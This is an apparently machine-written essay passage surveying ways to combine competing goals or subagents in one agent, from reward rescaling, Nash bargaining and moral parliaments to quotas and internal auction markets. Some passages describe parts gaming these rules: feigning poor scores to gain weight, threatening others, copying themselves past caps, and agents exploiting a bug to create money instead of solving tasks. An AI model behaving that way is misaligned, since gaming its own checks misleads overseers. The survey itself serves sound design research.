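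Developers of language models already use a version of this. When they add up several rewards during training, the reward that varies most can dominate the total, as Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found in *MO-GRPO*. Giving every reward the same spread before adding them helps to prevent this, but it can also remove intended differences. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained models on medical questions with a checklist for each answer, on which an essential item had a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3. Each item was either met or not met, so giving every item the same spread removed the effect of the weights.

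A designer can instead apply such weights after the rescaling. Even then, the weights may have less effect than expected, because some goals can be harder to achieve than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping its answers within a length limit. The length goal was much easier to learn, and halving its weight barely changed how often the model met it.

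### Making each extra unit count for less

Rescaling changes the parts' units but not the additive rule, which tends to be all or nothing when the budget is fixed, as it was with Alice and Bob's cakes. Suppose an agent has 10 units of time to split between two goals, with weights of 1 and 1.1. If it gives x units to the first goal, the weighted sum is x + 1.1(10 − x), or 11 − 0.1x. This is largest when x = 0, so the second goal gets all the time even though it is only slightly more important.

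Now suppose each goal has diminishing returns, so that its value is the square root of the time it gets. The agent maximises

√x + 1.1√(10 − x)

and the best split is about 4.5 units for the first goal and 5.5 for the second. The first unit of time that a goal receives adds 1 to its square root, while the tenth adds only about 0.16. Taking the last unit away from the second goal would therefore cost 1.1 × 0.16, or about 0.18, and giving it to the neglected goal would gain 1. The agent keeps moving time across until the next sliver is worth the same to both.

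This changes what counts as the best outcome, unlike a change of units. A designer should use it only if the returns diminish, as they do for sleep and food. Spreading effort evenly is a mistake for goals like building bridges, where ten half-finished ones are worth less than five complete ones.

The curve also has to apply to the total a goal has received so far, since the ninth hour of sleep should count for less than the second. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward of the type they studied can express any of the standard curves of this kind. The agent needs some record of how much each goal has already received. An animal carries part of that record in its body. A full stomach, for example, reflects recent meals.

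Montero and colleagues use a related tool, a soft minimum, which gives the most weight to the goal with the lowest score. Suppose one answer scores 2 on one goal and −2 on another, and a second answer scores 0 on both. Both have a plain average of 0. At a moderate setting, the soft minimum is about −1.3 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

Both methods give a part more influence when it does badly, so a part can also gain influence by appearing to do badly. Montero and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable scores by giving each yes-or-no score for one checklist item an even chance of being flipped. This made the item's scores worthless, but its weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under the soft minimum and to 2.10 times under a strict minimum, which counts only the worst goal. These errors were random, and a part that learned to understate its own satisfaction could presumably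 gain more.

### Goals that can have too much

With square roots, more is always better, so even a well-supplied goal keeps a slight claim on the next unit. A homeostatic goal aims at a target, and going past the target is as bad as falling short. One simple version gives each goal a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the target:

penalty = (amount − target)²

If an agent has ten units to divide between two goals with targets of 4 and 5, it gives them 4 and 5 and leaves one unit unused. Multiplying the second goal's penalty by ten doesn't change this split, because a sixth unit wouldn't reduce that penalty. The parts' scales matter only when there aren't enough units to meet every target.

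Suppose both targets are 8 and there are still only 10 units. The table shows how many of them the first goal gets under each method, if its own weight stays at 1:

| Weight of the second goal | Plain sum | Square roots | Targets of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Using square roots protects the first goal when the weights are close, but hardly protects it when they differ tenfold. Using targets protects it better. The first goal always keeps at least 2 units, however large the second goal's weight becomes, because the second never takes more than 8.

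*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* proposes this approach for building robots that have to recharge, control their temperature, do housework and replace worn parts, all with one body. The approach is based on the idea from physiology that the body keeps its internal state nearly constant.

This protection depends on how well the targets are set. If Work can raise its own target from 8 hours to 20, it gets back most of what it lost. Many goals also have no natural target. A body can hold too much water, but it is hard to name an amount of medical knowledge that would be too much. Limiting the hours spent pursuing that knowledge would limit the effort, not the goal.

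### How much each part should matter

All these methods require somebody to decide how important each part is. Range rescaling makes every part's best and worst outcomes equally important, which is a substantial judgement even though it looks neutral. With an arbiter, the reward for the whole determines each part's importance, and with homeostatic goals, the targets and the penalty for missing them do. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes its author's attempt, with three colleagues, to find a principled way to rescale each utility function separately, and reports that in a certain sense the attempt failed.

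A researcher can measure how much food a thirsty animal will give up for water, and so find the rate at which it trades one need for the other. But that rate only describes how the animal balances its needs, and it may balance them badly. The rats that chose brain stimulation over food also traded at a measurable rate, but they would have starved if they had continued.

Survival and reproduction provide a sort of outside standard for comparing a wild animal's drives. Simpkins and Isbell set the standard for the simulated rabbit when they wrote the score. A person's drives are harder to compare because people disagree about what a life is for. If one person wants an ambitious friend to get eight hours' sleep and another wants her to finish her novel, they could agree on every Q-value in the table for eleven at night and still give Work different weights.

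## Can a vote or a bargain settle disagreements fairly?

If nobody can say how much one part's demands should count against another's, a designer might let the parts vote. Voting doesn't require measuring their demands in common units, because it uses only the order in which each part ranks the options. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) applies this kind of result to machines made of several learning parts, with the parts as voters and the machine's possible actions as candidates.

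### Five reasonable conditions

Simpkins and Isbell list the conditions that a rule for choosing actions would ideally meet:

- It works for any set of parts, whatever they prefer.
- If every part prefers the same action, the rule chooses it.
- The choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether some other action is available.
- Multiplying all of one part's Q-values by the same number doesn't change the choice.
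- No part gets its way all the time.

With only two actions, a majority vote meets all five, apart from ties. With three or more, no rule does.

A voting cycle shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose that one night the parts of the invented person rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Eat | Go to bed | Work |
| Sleep | Go to bed | Work | Eat |
| Work | Work | Eat | Go to bed |

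Two of the three parts would rather eat than go to bed, two would rather go to bed than work, and two would rather work than eat. Whatever the person does, a majority of the parts would prefer something else.

Suppose the rule breaks the deadlock in favor of eating. Then a guest falls asleep in the person's bed, so the only options left are eating and working, and a majority prefers working. The person switches from eating to working because an option they weren't going to take has disappeared.

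The condition about multiplying prevents the rule from breaking the cycle by favoring the part that cares most. Hunger may prefer eating by a wide margin, but dividing its numbers by a thousand makes the margin tiny, and the rule has to give the same answer in both cases.

The theorem doesn't show how often a given rule will go wrong. If the options lie along a line, such as four to ten hours of sleep, and each part prefers options closer to its favourite, majority voting among an odd number of parts never produces a cycle. The votes of Hunger, Sleep and Work formed a cycle because their options had no such order.

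### What each rule gives up

Every practical rule breaks at least one of the conditions. Adding up Q-values breaks the condition that multiplying one part's values by a positive constant shouldn't change the choice, which is why the rabbit's behaviour changed when one part's values grew tenfold. Rescaling every part's values to the same range fixes that, but makes the choice depend on options that would never be chosen.

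If majority voting between pairs of actions is allowed to sometimes give no answer, it meets Arrow's other conditions, according to Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*. Wentworth's pizza committee also gives no answer when its members disagree, and keeps the pizza it has. Such a deadlock would do more harm to an animal that is both hungry and thirsty.

Bhat and colleagues proposed a "benevolent dictator", a special component that chooses for all the parts, and Arbi-Q's arbiter is one way to build it. This design breaks the ban on dictators if the arbiter counts as a part. It is still better than having Hunger or Work as dictator, since the arbiter can favour different parts at different times. But the dispute about fairness becomes a dispute about what the arbiter should be rewarded for.

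### Multiplying the gains

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, takes a different approach. For each option, it works out how much each part gains compared with what it would get if the parts reached no agreement. It then multiplies the gains and chooses the option with the largest product. Suppose that without agreement both parts get nothing:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Sum | Product |
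|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Option B | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Option C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Adding the two parts' numbers ranks C last, although it's the only option that gives both parts a decent result. Multiplying them ranks C first. If Part 1's numbers all become ten times larger, the sums for A, B and C change to 101, 20 and 55, so A wins easily. The products change to 100, 100 and 250, so C still wins.

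Maximising the product of the gains gives the same choice as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The rule therefore works a little like the square roots in the earlier example of dividing ten units of time, but it protects a neglected part more strongly, because the product is zero if any part gains nothing.

If the parts have unequal weights, the rule raises each gain to the power of its part's weight before multiplying. Option C beats A and B as long as neither part has more than about 70 per cent of the weight. If Part 1 has 90 per cent, A wins. The rule removes the problem of units, but someone still has to choose the weights.

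The product also stops making sense if no option is better for every part than having no agreement. For example, two losses multiplied together make a positive number. Nash's rule avoids the impossibility result partly because it doesn't cover such cases, and partly because it uses extra information about what happens if the parts don't agree.

### How a part could gain by threats

That extra information can decide the result. Suppose Part 1 would get 4 without an agreement and Part 2 would still get nothing. Part 1 now gains 6 from option A and only 1 from C, and it would refuse B. The product of the two parts' gains is 6 for A and 5 for C, so Part 1 gets its favourite.

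Part 1 can also win by threatening to make disagreement worse for Part 2. If Part 1 would still get 0 without an agreement but Part 2 would get −4, the products are 50 for A, 14 for B and 45 for C, so A wins. The threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt both parts. If they would get −1 and −5 without an agreement, A still beats C by 66 to 60.

A part that could make a person miserable whenever it didn't get its way would have this kind of power. It wouldn't need to understand threats, because if the other parts gave in each time it caused trouble, ordinary learning could teach it to cause trouble more often.

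A designer could prevent this by fixing the no-agreement point in advance, but there is no obvious way to choose it. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) faces the same difficulty. It considers a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and treats the theories as bargainers, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it. Moral theories can't break off a negotiation, so nothing determines what would happen if they did.

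Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that the no-agreement point could be the worst available result for each theory, a lottery in which one theory gets to decide, or doing nothing. Each choice favours some parties over others. For example, if the parts of a mind do nothing when they can't agree, a part that finds doing nothing acceptable has a strong bargaining position, much as it would with a veto.

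### One decision or many

The result also depends on how many decisions the parts settle at once. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die. She also has to choose whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She is evenly divided between two theories. One says that killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but that preventing extinction is far more important than either. The other slightly prefers helping the homeless, but says that killing is far worse than letting die. They value the combinations like this:

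| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the result is two coin tosses, worth an average of 0 to each theory. If they bargain over both choices together, each can concede the choice that matters less to it, and they settle on the combination worth 9 to each.

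Hunger and Sleep would likewise do better to bargain over a whole day than over each minute separately, because Sleep could give way at breakfast and Hunger at midnight. The best bargain would cover the person's whole life, but that is far too complicated to work out, and any smaller set of decisions is somewhat arbitrary.

### Fairness between possible futures

Nash bargaining can also rank a coin toss above both of its possible results, which ordinary expected utility never does. If the parts can toss a coin between A and B, each expects 5.5. The product is 30.25, which is higher than the product for A, B or C.

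Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, thinks it can be reasonable to settle disagreements between parts by a bargain. In his approach, geometric rationality, an agent compares options by the geometric average of its parts' expected utilities. The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product. If each part would get zero without an agreement, this method makes the same choice as Nash bargaining.

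Garrabrant rejects an axiom of expected utility called independence. It says that if an agent prefers Boston to Atlanta, then adding the same chance of going to California to both options shouldn't reverse that preference. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, but Bob may get a wonderful job in California. With invented numbers, their choice could look like this:

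| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.6 | 8.2 | 21.3 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. Without the job, they'd choose Boston. But since Bob will probably get California, it seems fair for Alice to get Atlanta if he doesn't.

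Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they redid the calculation, they would accept, paying to undo their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they should keep the plan because it was fair when they made it. That makes sense for a couple who trust each other. Inside a mind, though, the part in Bob's position has to accept Atlanta in return for a move to California that never happened, and something has to stop it from reopening the question.

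Critics replied that an ordinary utility function could describe the couple if it counted Bob's job offer as part of the outcome. Atlanta after losing a chance at California would then be a different outcome from Atlanta without ever having had that chance. Others said that Garrabrant was describing a way for people to settle disputes, which needn't have the properties of one person's preferences. I think this is partly a dispute about what to call a preference, but the couple still has the problem of keeping their agreement, whatever we call it.

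Another objection was that Bob could pay Alice to move to Boston. Garrabrant had deliberately chosen a decision too big for such a payment. But payments can matter a lot when possible. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes two people who split some tokens, although one values them much more. Both could do better if that person took all the tokens and paid the other. Parts of a mind don't have money, but they might trade hours or turns.

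*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilds Garrabrant's idea from simpler pieces, while *On The Independence Axiom* argues that the standard theory relies on independence far more than its defenders usually admit.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less convinced that the coin toss is an advantage. Someone who can't decide between two charities may want to give half the money to each. If the value of a donation rises in proportion to its size, Nash's rule rates this split no higher than a coin toss that gives everything to one charity. Most people who want to split the money probably wouldn't accept the toss. This is less of a problem for hunger and sleep, because a coin toss between no food and no sleep has a terrible average result for both.

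### Moral theories on a trolley track

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built agents whose parts were moral theories and tested two ways for the theories to vote. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. An agent could reach a switch and send the trolley towards one person instead. In these simulations, everyone harmed counted under utilitarianism, but only people harmed by the agent's actions counted under deontology.

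They called one method Nash voting. It works like this:

1. Each theory starts with an equal budget of votes.
2. At every step, it can vote for or against each action, using as much of its budget as it likes.
3. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each theory pays for the votes it used, and has no more say if it runs out.

The theories learn how to vote by trial and error. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium rather than to multiplying gains. In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing only its own votes.

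In the other method, variance voting, the agent calculates the votes instead of letting the theories choose them. It divides each theory's Q-values by how widely they typically vary between actions, multiplies the results by the theory's credence, and adds them up across theories. This prevents exaggerated votes, as long as a theory can't change its own Q-values.

With one trolley, the number of people in danger didn't affect the result of Nash voting. Each theory used its whole budget of votes on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won whether the trolley was about to hit two people or ten. The agent did better when it had to cover two trolleys with one budget and didn't know how many people the second would threaten. The theories then saved some votes when the first decision was less important. The result of variance voting depended on the number of people even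 with one trolley.

Another test included a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, send it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit X people:

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best action for utilitarianism and not too bad for deontology. Variance voting chose this compromise when the credences in the two theories were close. Nash voting essentially never did, because whichever theory was slightly stronger could impose its preferred action. Nash voting did sometimes choose the compromise when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

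These experiments were small, with one training run for each version, and Nash voting had trouble settling on a stable result. But the failures are useful even though the agents are simple, because they have clear explanations.

### The doomsday option

Variance voting failed a different test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that would harm a huge number of people. Pressing it would never be the best option under either theory, but adding it often changed the agent's decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

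A single decision with five people on the main track shows what went wrong:

| | Divert to one person | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Without the doomsday option, dividing by the variation gives both theories equally strong preferences between the other two actions, so utilitarianism wins with just over half the credence. With doomsday included, utilitarianism's values have a standard deviation of about 140, and dividing by it makes the difference of 4 between diverting and doing nothing very small. Deontology's values have a standard deviation of only 4.5, so its difference of 1 shrinks much less. The trolley is now diverted only if utilitarianism has more than about 89 per cent of the credence.

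In effect, utilitarianism has used up most of its influence opposing something that wasn't going to happen. A part that could present its rivals with horrible options might weaken them this way. Ecoffet and Lehman raise a similar worry about Nash voting, that one theory might create emergencies to make another use up its votes, but they didn't test it.

One repair is to measure the variation only after removing any option that every theory ranks below some other option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest a similar repair. This removes the doomsday button, but it wouldn't if a third theory slightly preferred doomsday. Ecoffet and Lehman say it isn't clear how to extend the repair to more complicated cases.

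### A parliament inside the head

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that someone who is unsure about morality could imagine a parliament of moral theories. He developed the idea with Toby Ord, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out in detail. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

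In the main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie. She has 30 per cent credence that the welfare of pigs also matters but that of clams doesn't, which favours the linguine with clams. She has 10 per cent credence that the welfare of all animals matters, which favours the lentil curry, and 20 per cent credence in a rule against eating pork.

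If she follows her favourite theory, she eats the pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. If she chooses whatever is most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine. Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably settle on the curry. It isn't most delegates' first choice, but nobody strongly objects to it.

An ordinary majority vote gives a large party little reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Ngo favoured much the same method for his coalitions.

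Suppose one party has 60 per cent of the delegates and another has 40 per cent. Each values its own favourite at 100 and the other's at 0, but both value a compromise at 99. With majority voting, the larger party can take its favourite. With proportional chances, if both parties vote for their favourites, the larger party expects a value of 60 and the smaller expects 40, so both would much rather agree on the compromise.

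The voting method gives both parties a reason to agree on a compromise, but if ballots are secret, each can gain by breaking the agreement. If the smaller party votes for the compromise, the larger party can raise its own expected result from 99 to 99.6 by voting for its favourite instead. The smaller party has the same incentive. If both vote for their favourites, their expected results fall back to 60 and 40.

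Leaving the decision to chance is also dangerous. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with 0.1 per cent credence under which the internet should be shut down forever. If that theory has a 0.1 per cent chance of winning each vote, its chance of winning at least once in 1,000 votes is about 63 per cent.

Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. They admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice. In a thought experiment, we can assume that the delegates don't know. But parts of a machine that learned from experience might discover that small parties never win, and then a large party would have no reason to compromise.

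The parliament can also get caught in the same cycle as Hunger, Sleep and Work. If it considers one decision at a time, it may make a series of choices that every delegate likes less than some other series. Considering all the decisions together avoids this, but Kira would have to plan every future choice before acting on the first.

### When one theory claims enormous stakes

A parliament is attractive partly because the main alternative can let a very unlikely theory take over, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. That alternative multiplies each theory's values by the credence in that theory and adds up the results, treating credences like the probabilities in expected utility.

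*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms in time. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, but the chance that they are home is only 50 per cent. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two people. The robot's version of deontology requires it to save the person it can see.

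| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted total | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has 99 per cent credence in the theory on which it should go left. Deontology determines the choice because the numbers it assigns are so large.

If those numbers are large only because deontology is measured in different units, rescaling can solve the problem. Szabo and colleagues assume that the units are comparable and that the stakes really are that high under deontology. They propose the weighted median, which is the value in the middle when each theory counts in proportion to its credence. In this case it matches the utilitarian choice, so the robot goes left. They prove that it avoids fanaticism as they define it. They also propose averaging the values after dropping the most extreme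 ones, which gives less protection against fanaticism.

A serious drawback of the median is that, with two theories, it always matches the one with more than half the credence, however much is at stake according to the other. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that eating meat is fine and only slightly prefers it to vegetarian food, but has 40 per cent credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. Under the median, they should eat the meat. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it may well be right to refuse, and I agree that a rule should at least allow for that possibility.

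In a parliament, a theory can't get more delegates by claiming that everything is extremely important. It can only choose where to use the influence it has. Nash bargaining gives some protection too, but not if a badly chosen no-agreement point brings back the threat problem. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence would lose 1 by giving way to a theory with 1 per cent, but would lose another 1,000 if they failed to agree. If failing to agree would hardly hurt the smaller theory, it can get its way.

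It's also hard to say when paying attention to high stakes becomes fanatical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost certain that insects can't suffer. But there are about 10 billion billion insects alive at any time, so even a tiny chance that they suffer could lead her to devote her life to helping them. Some people find that absurd, while others think the number of insects should matter that much.

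Newberry and Ord cite an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every way of handling uncertainty has one of three problems. It may be fanatical, letting tiny chances of enormous gains decide everything. It may reject even a slightly smaller chance of a vastly larger gain. Or it may make circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The parliament avoids fanaticism but sometimes makes circular choices.

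### Ranking, imagining and setting credences

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank moral theories by priority. In its example, one theory recommends stealing insulin and another recommends waiting. If one ranks higher, its judgement comes first. This gives a clear answer, but a trivial difference under the higher theory can override a disaster under the lower one. Disagreements between theories of equal rank must still be settled some other way.

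*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to imagine a negotiation. The model lists everyone affected, thinks of possible actions, and predicts what those affected would agree to if they all sought mutual benefit. This avoids training separate bargainers. But one model plays every side, so a bias in it could affect all of them.

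Most of these methods also need someone to decide how much credence each theory should have, and *Accounting for Context* (2026) is mainly about shaping moral credences. Ecoffet and Lehman leave the decision to the designer or a survey of the people affected, but they hope future agents could learn better credences from experience. That might correct a designer's mistake, but it would also give a theory a new way to gain power, by steering the agent towards experiences that make the theory look right.

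## Can quotas, budgets or markets stop a takeover?

Voting and bargaining rules determine how much a part's wishes count. A designer can also cap the hours or computing time a part uses, or the number of decisions it wins. If Work is limited to ten hours a day, it can't get more by multiplying its Q-values by a thousand.

A cap like this needs no common scale for the parts' wishes, because an hour is the same length for Work as for Sleep. But it ignores how urgent the work is. A weekly budget of 70 hours would let Work use 16 hours on the day before a deadline and fewer later in the week. It would also let Work use all 70 hours at once, which is almost three days without sleep. A designer would therefore want to limit both the total and how fast a part can use it.

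### Caps and copies

The robot Robin's priority manager got around a cap on each part by making ninety-nine copies of itself, so a cap has to cover a part and all its copies together. Work would need only one copy, because two versions with ten hours each use twenty hours, as much as Work took on the day it dominated the others.

Equal shares have the same weakness. If Hunger, Sleep and Work each start with a third of the day, Work can gain by copying itself:

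| Versions of Work | Work's total share, equal shares per part | Work's total share, equal shares per family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 18 | 90% | 33% |

Copies distort votes as well. At eleven at night, the parts' Q-values added up to 11 for going to bed and 7 for working. Each extra copy of Work adds 3 to bed and 6 to working, so with two extra copies, working wins 19 to 17.

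Changing the units doesn't change the result of Nash bargaining, but adding versions of a part can. In the earlier example, option A gave the two parts gains of 10 and 1, option C gave them 5 each, and C won because the product of its gains was larger, 25 to 10. If there are three versions of Part 1, its gain enters the product three times, and A wins by 1,000 to 625.

Splitting an option in two can also change the result. Suppose each part votes for its favourite option, and eating beats going to bed by four votes to three. If the ballot instead lists soup and toast separately, and two parts vote for each, bed wins with three votes.

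An early learning program used a quota to deal with a similar problem. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes CS-1, which John Holland and Judith Reitman built in 1978. CS-1 evolved simple rules for a seven-location maze. It always started in the middle, and an internal value determined whether it should go left or right. The evolutionary process tended to settle on a single general rule, which would have left the program able to go only one way. Holland and Reitman ran the process separately for each action, so the rules for going left and right couldn't crowd each other out.

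### What counts as a copy?

A rule is copy-proof if replacing a part with several identical copies never changes the winning action or the other parts' shares. The simplest way to achieve this is to give each family one budget and one vote for its members to divide. But someone has to decide which parts belong to the same family.

A record of which part created which would catch Robin's manager, but not a part that influenced an existing neighbour until both had the same aim. Comparing behaviour would miss a copy with one unimportant preference changed if the test required an exact match. A looser test could give Hunger and Thirst a single vote between them, because both may favour going to the kitchen all day, though for different reasons, and the animal needs both food and water.

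Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) define independence precisely in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, though for a different purpose. They wanted a learning program to be able to correct one decision without disturbing the others. Roughly, two parts are independent if knowing the code of one doesn't help to write a shorter description of the other. Identical copies fail this test because one description serves for both.

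No program can compute this kind of independence in general. Chang and colleagues instead examine how the learning algorithm is built, including whether the parts share adjustable numbers and whether their training signals share a hidden source. A designer can do this for a system whose design is known. But even parts that start out independent become dependent over many rounds of training as they learn to work together, so dependence is weak evidence that one part is a copy of another.

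A guaranteed minimum avoids some of the difficulty. If Sleep always gets seven hours a day, Work and all its copies get at most 17 between them, and nobody has to identify the copies. But the guarantee must apply only to a list of named parts, or every copy of Work could claim a minimum too. A genuinely new part would then have no protection until someone added it to the list.

### Paying for control

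In an internal market, a part has to pay whenever it takes control. Ngo proposed auctions of this kind for his coalitions, and programmers have been building them since the 1980s. The usual design works like this:

1. Every part that can act in the present situation makes a bid.
2. The highest bidder takes control and pays its bid to the part that acted just before it.
3. The winner acts and collects any reward that follows.
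4. The next winner pays it, and the process repeats.

Suppose three parts prepare a meal, which earns a reward of 10 when it reaches the table. The first has nobody to pay, so its bid goes to the system itself:

| | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Cook | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Serve | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Shop never receives the reward directly, but it earns money because Cook will pay for a kitchen with food in it. If Cook bids 12 instead of 7, it still gets only 9 from Serve, so it loses 3 on every meal and uses up its savings of 30 after ten meals. Exaggeration worked under several of the voting rules because the part that exaggerated lost nothing by it, whereas here that part has to pay the others.

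### Holland's bucket brigade

Holland called his version the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who passed water to a fire. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, applies it to programs made of many rules, each of which states a condition and an action. A rule's strength works as its savings, and it bids a fixed fraction of them:

bid = c × specificity × strength

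Here c is a small constant, such as 1/8, and specificity measures how much information the rule's condition requires. Suppose a rule bids an eighth of its strength and earns 10 each time it wins. At a strength of 160 it bids 20, so a win lowers its strength to 150. At a strength of 40 it bids 5, so a win raises its strength to 45. In both cases its strength approaches 80, where its bid equals its income. The bid becomes an estimate of what the rule's action is worth.

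Losing an auction can even help a rule. A general rule is often wrong, but a more specific exception can outbid it in the cases where it would fail. The exception then takes control, and the general rule doesn't lose its bid on a mistake. Holland expected layers of rules and exceptions to develop this way.

Holland also considered a parasite, a rule that sends the right message to collect a payment without doing the work that makes the next step possible. Because the next rule often can't act, the parasite pays its own bid, gets nothing back, and eventually becomes too weak to compete. He set aside the case in which the parasite and the useful rule are active together.

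In Holland's system, the rules that are active when a reward arrives share it. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule can therefore profit by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm. They report that Holland's systems rarely kept stable chains of more than a few rules. Bull also describes the full design as disappointing in practice, although a simplified version by Stewart Wilson learned to find food in a small grid world.

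### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's answer was to enforce property rights in his program, the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, he argued that the machine's prices would ensure that a new agent could enter only if its expected value was higher than that of its direct competitors.

The version Baum and Durdanovic tested has three principles: everything has an owner, no agent has to trade, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. The winner of each auction owns the entire simulated world until the next sale, so no other agent can claim a share of the reward. An agent can't bid more than it has. A rich agent can create a slightly altered child, but must provide the child's starting money from its own savings. Copying therefore gives the parent and its children no extra money in total, and the market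 works without identifying which agents are copies.

The main test was a puzzle called Blocks World, in which the program must copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. It gets a reward only when it has finished the copy and declared it done. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) had already solved such puzzles at any size, but with rewards for partial progress. With only the final reward, the best later run solved almost 90 per cent of puzzles with stacks of 200, using a built-in function that counted correct blocks. Without the function, the program managed stacks of about 50. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried got no further than stacks of eight, even with the function.

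The trained program had about a thousand agents that stacked blocks and only a few that cleared away mistakes. Those few still got control whenever the stack had a mistake near the bottom, because the stackers' bids were low then. In a majority vote, the stackers would have won every time.

The program did less well on other puzzles. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving. In Rush Hour, where the player slides cars to let one out, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles over several runs, but never more than nine in one run.

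Baum and Durdanovic also tried changing their market's rules. When they chose each winner at random, giving higher bids better odds, the program never solved a stack of more than six blocks. When a bug or a design change let agents create money, they learned to do that and stopped cooperating on the puzzles, so the market depends on rules that agents can't get around. A high tax was just as harmful, because it drained money until only more or less random agents were left.

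### Auctions at the second-highest price

Baum's agents had to evolve good bids. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) uses a Vickrey auction so that an honest bid is also the most profitable one. In this auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose the highest bidder wins control and pays the second-highest bid, and control is worth 6 to one part. If the best rival bids 4, the part pays 4 whether it bids 6 or 100. If the best rival bids 8, the part can win by bidding 100, but it then pays 8 and loses 2. So the part can never gain by bidding more than 6.

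A part can still overbid without being punished. Chang and colleagues give an example in which control is worth 1 to the first part and 2 to the second. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2, so it has no reason to raise its bid, and the worse part keeps control.

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to give every part a copy that uses the same learned bidding policy. If a part bids about 100, its copy does too, and whichever wins pays about 100 for something worth 1. Copies gave Work extra votes, but here they discourage overbidding. Chang and colleagues prove that honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, but not that learning always reaches it.

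In one test, the parts moved a program along a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Without copies, the program didn't learn the best behaviour. When the seller received the highest bid but the buyer paid only the second-highest, the difference created money, as Baum's bugs had done, and the part that moved left then outbid the part that moved right. The best version had copies and gave the seller exactly what the buyer paid.

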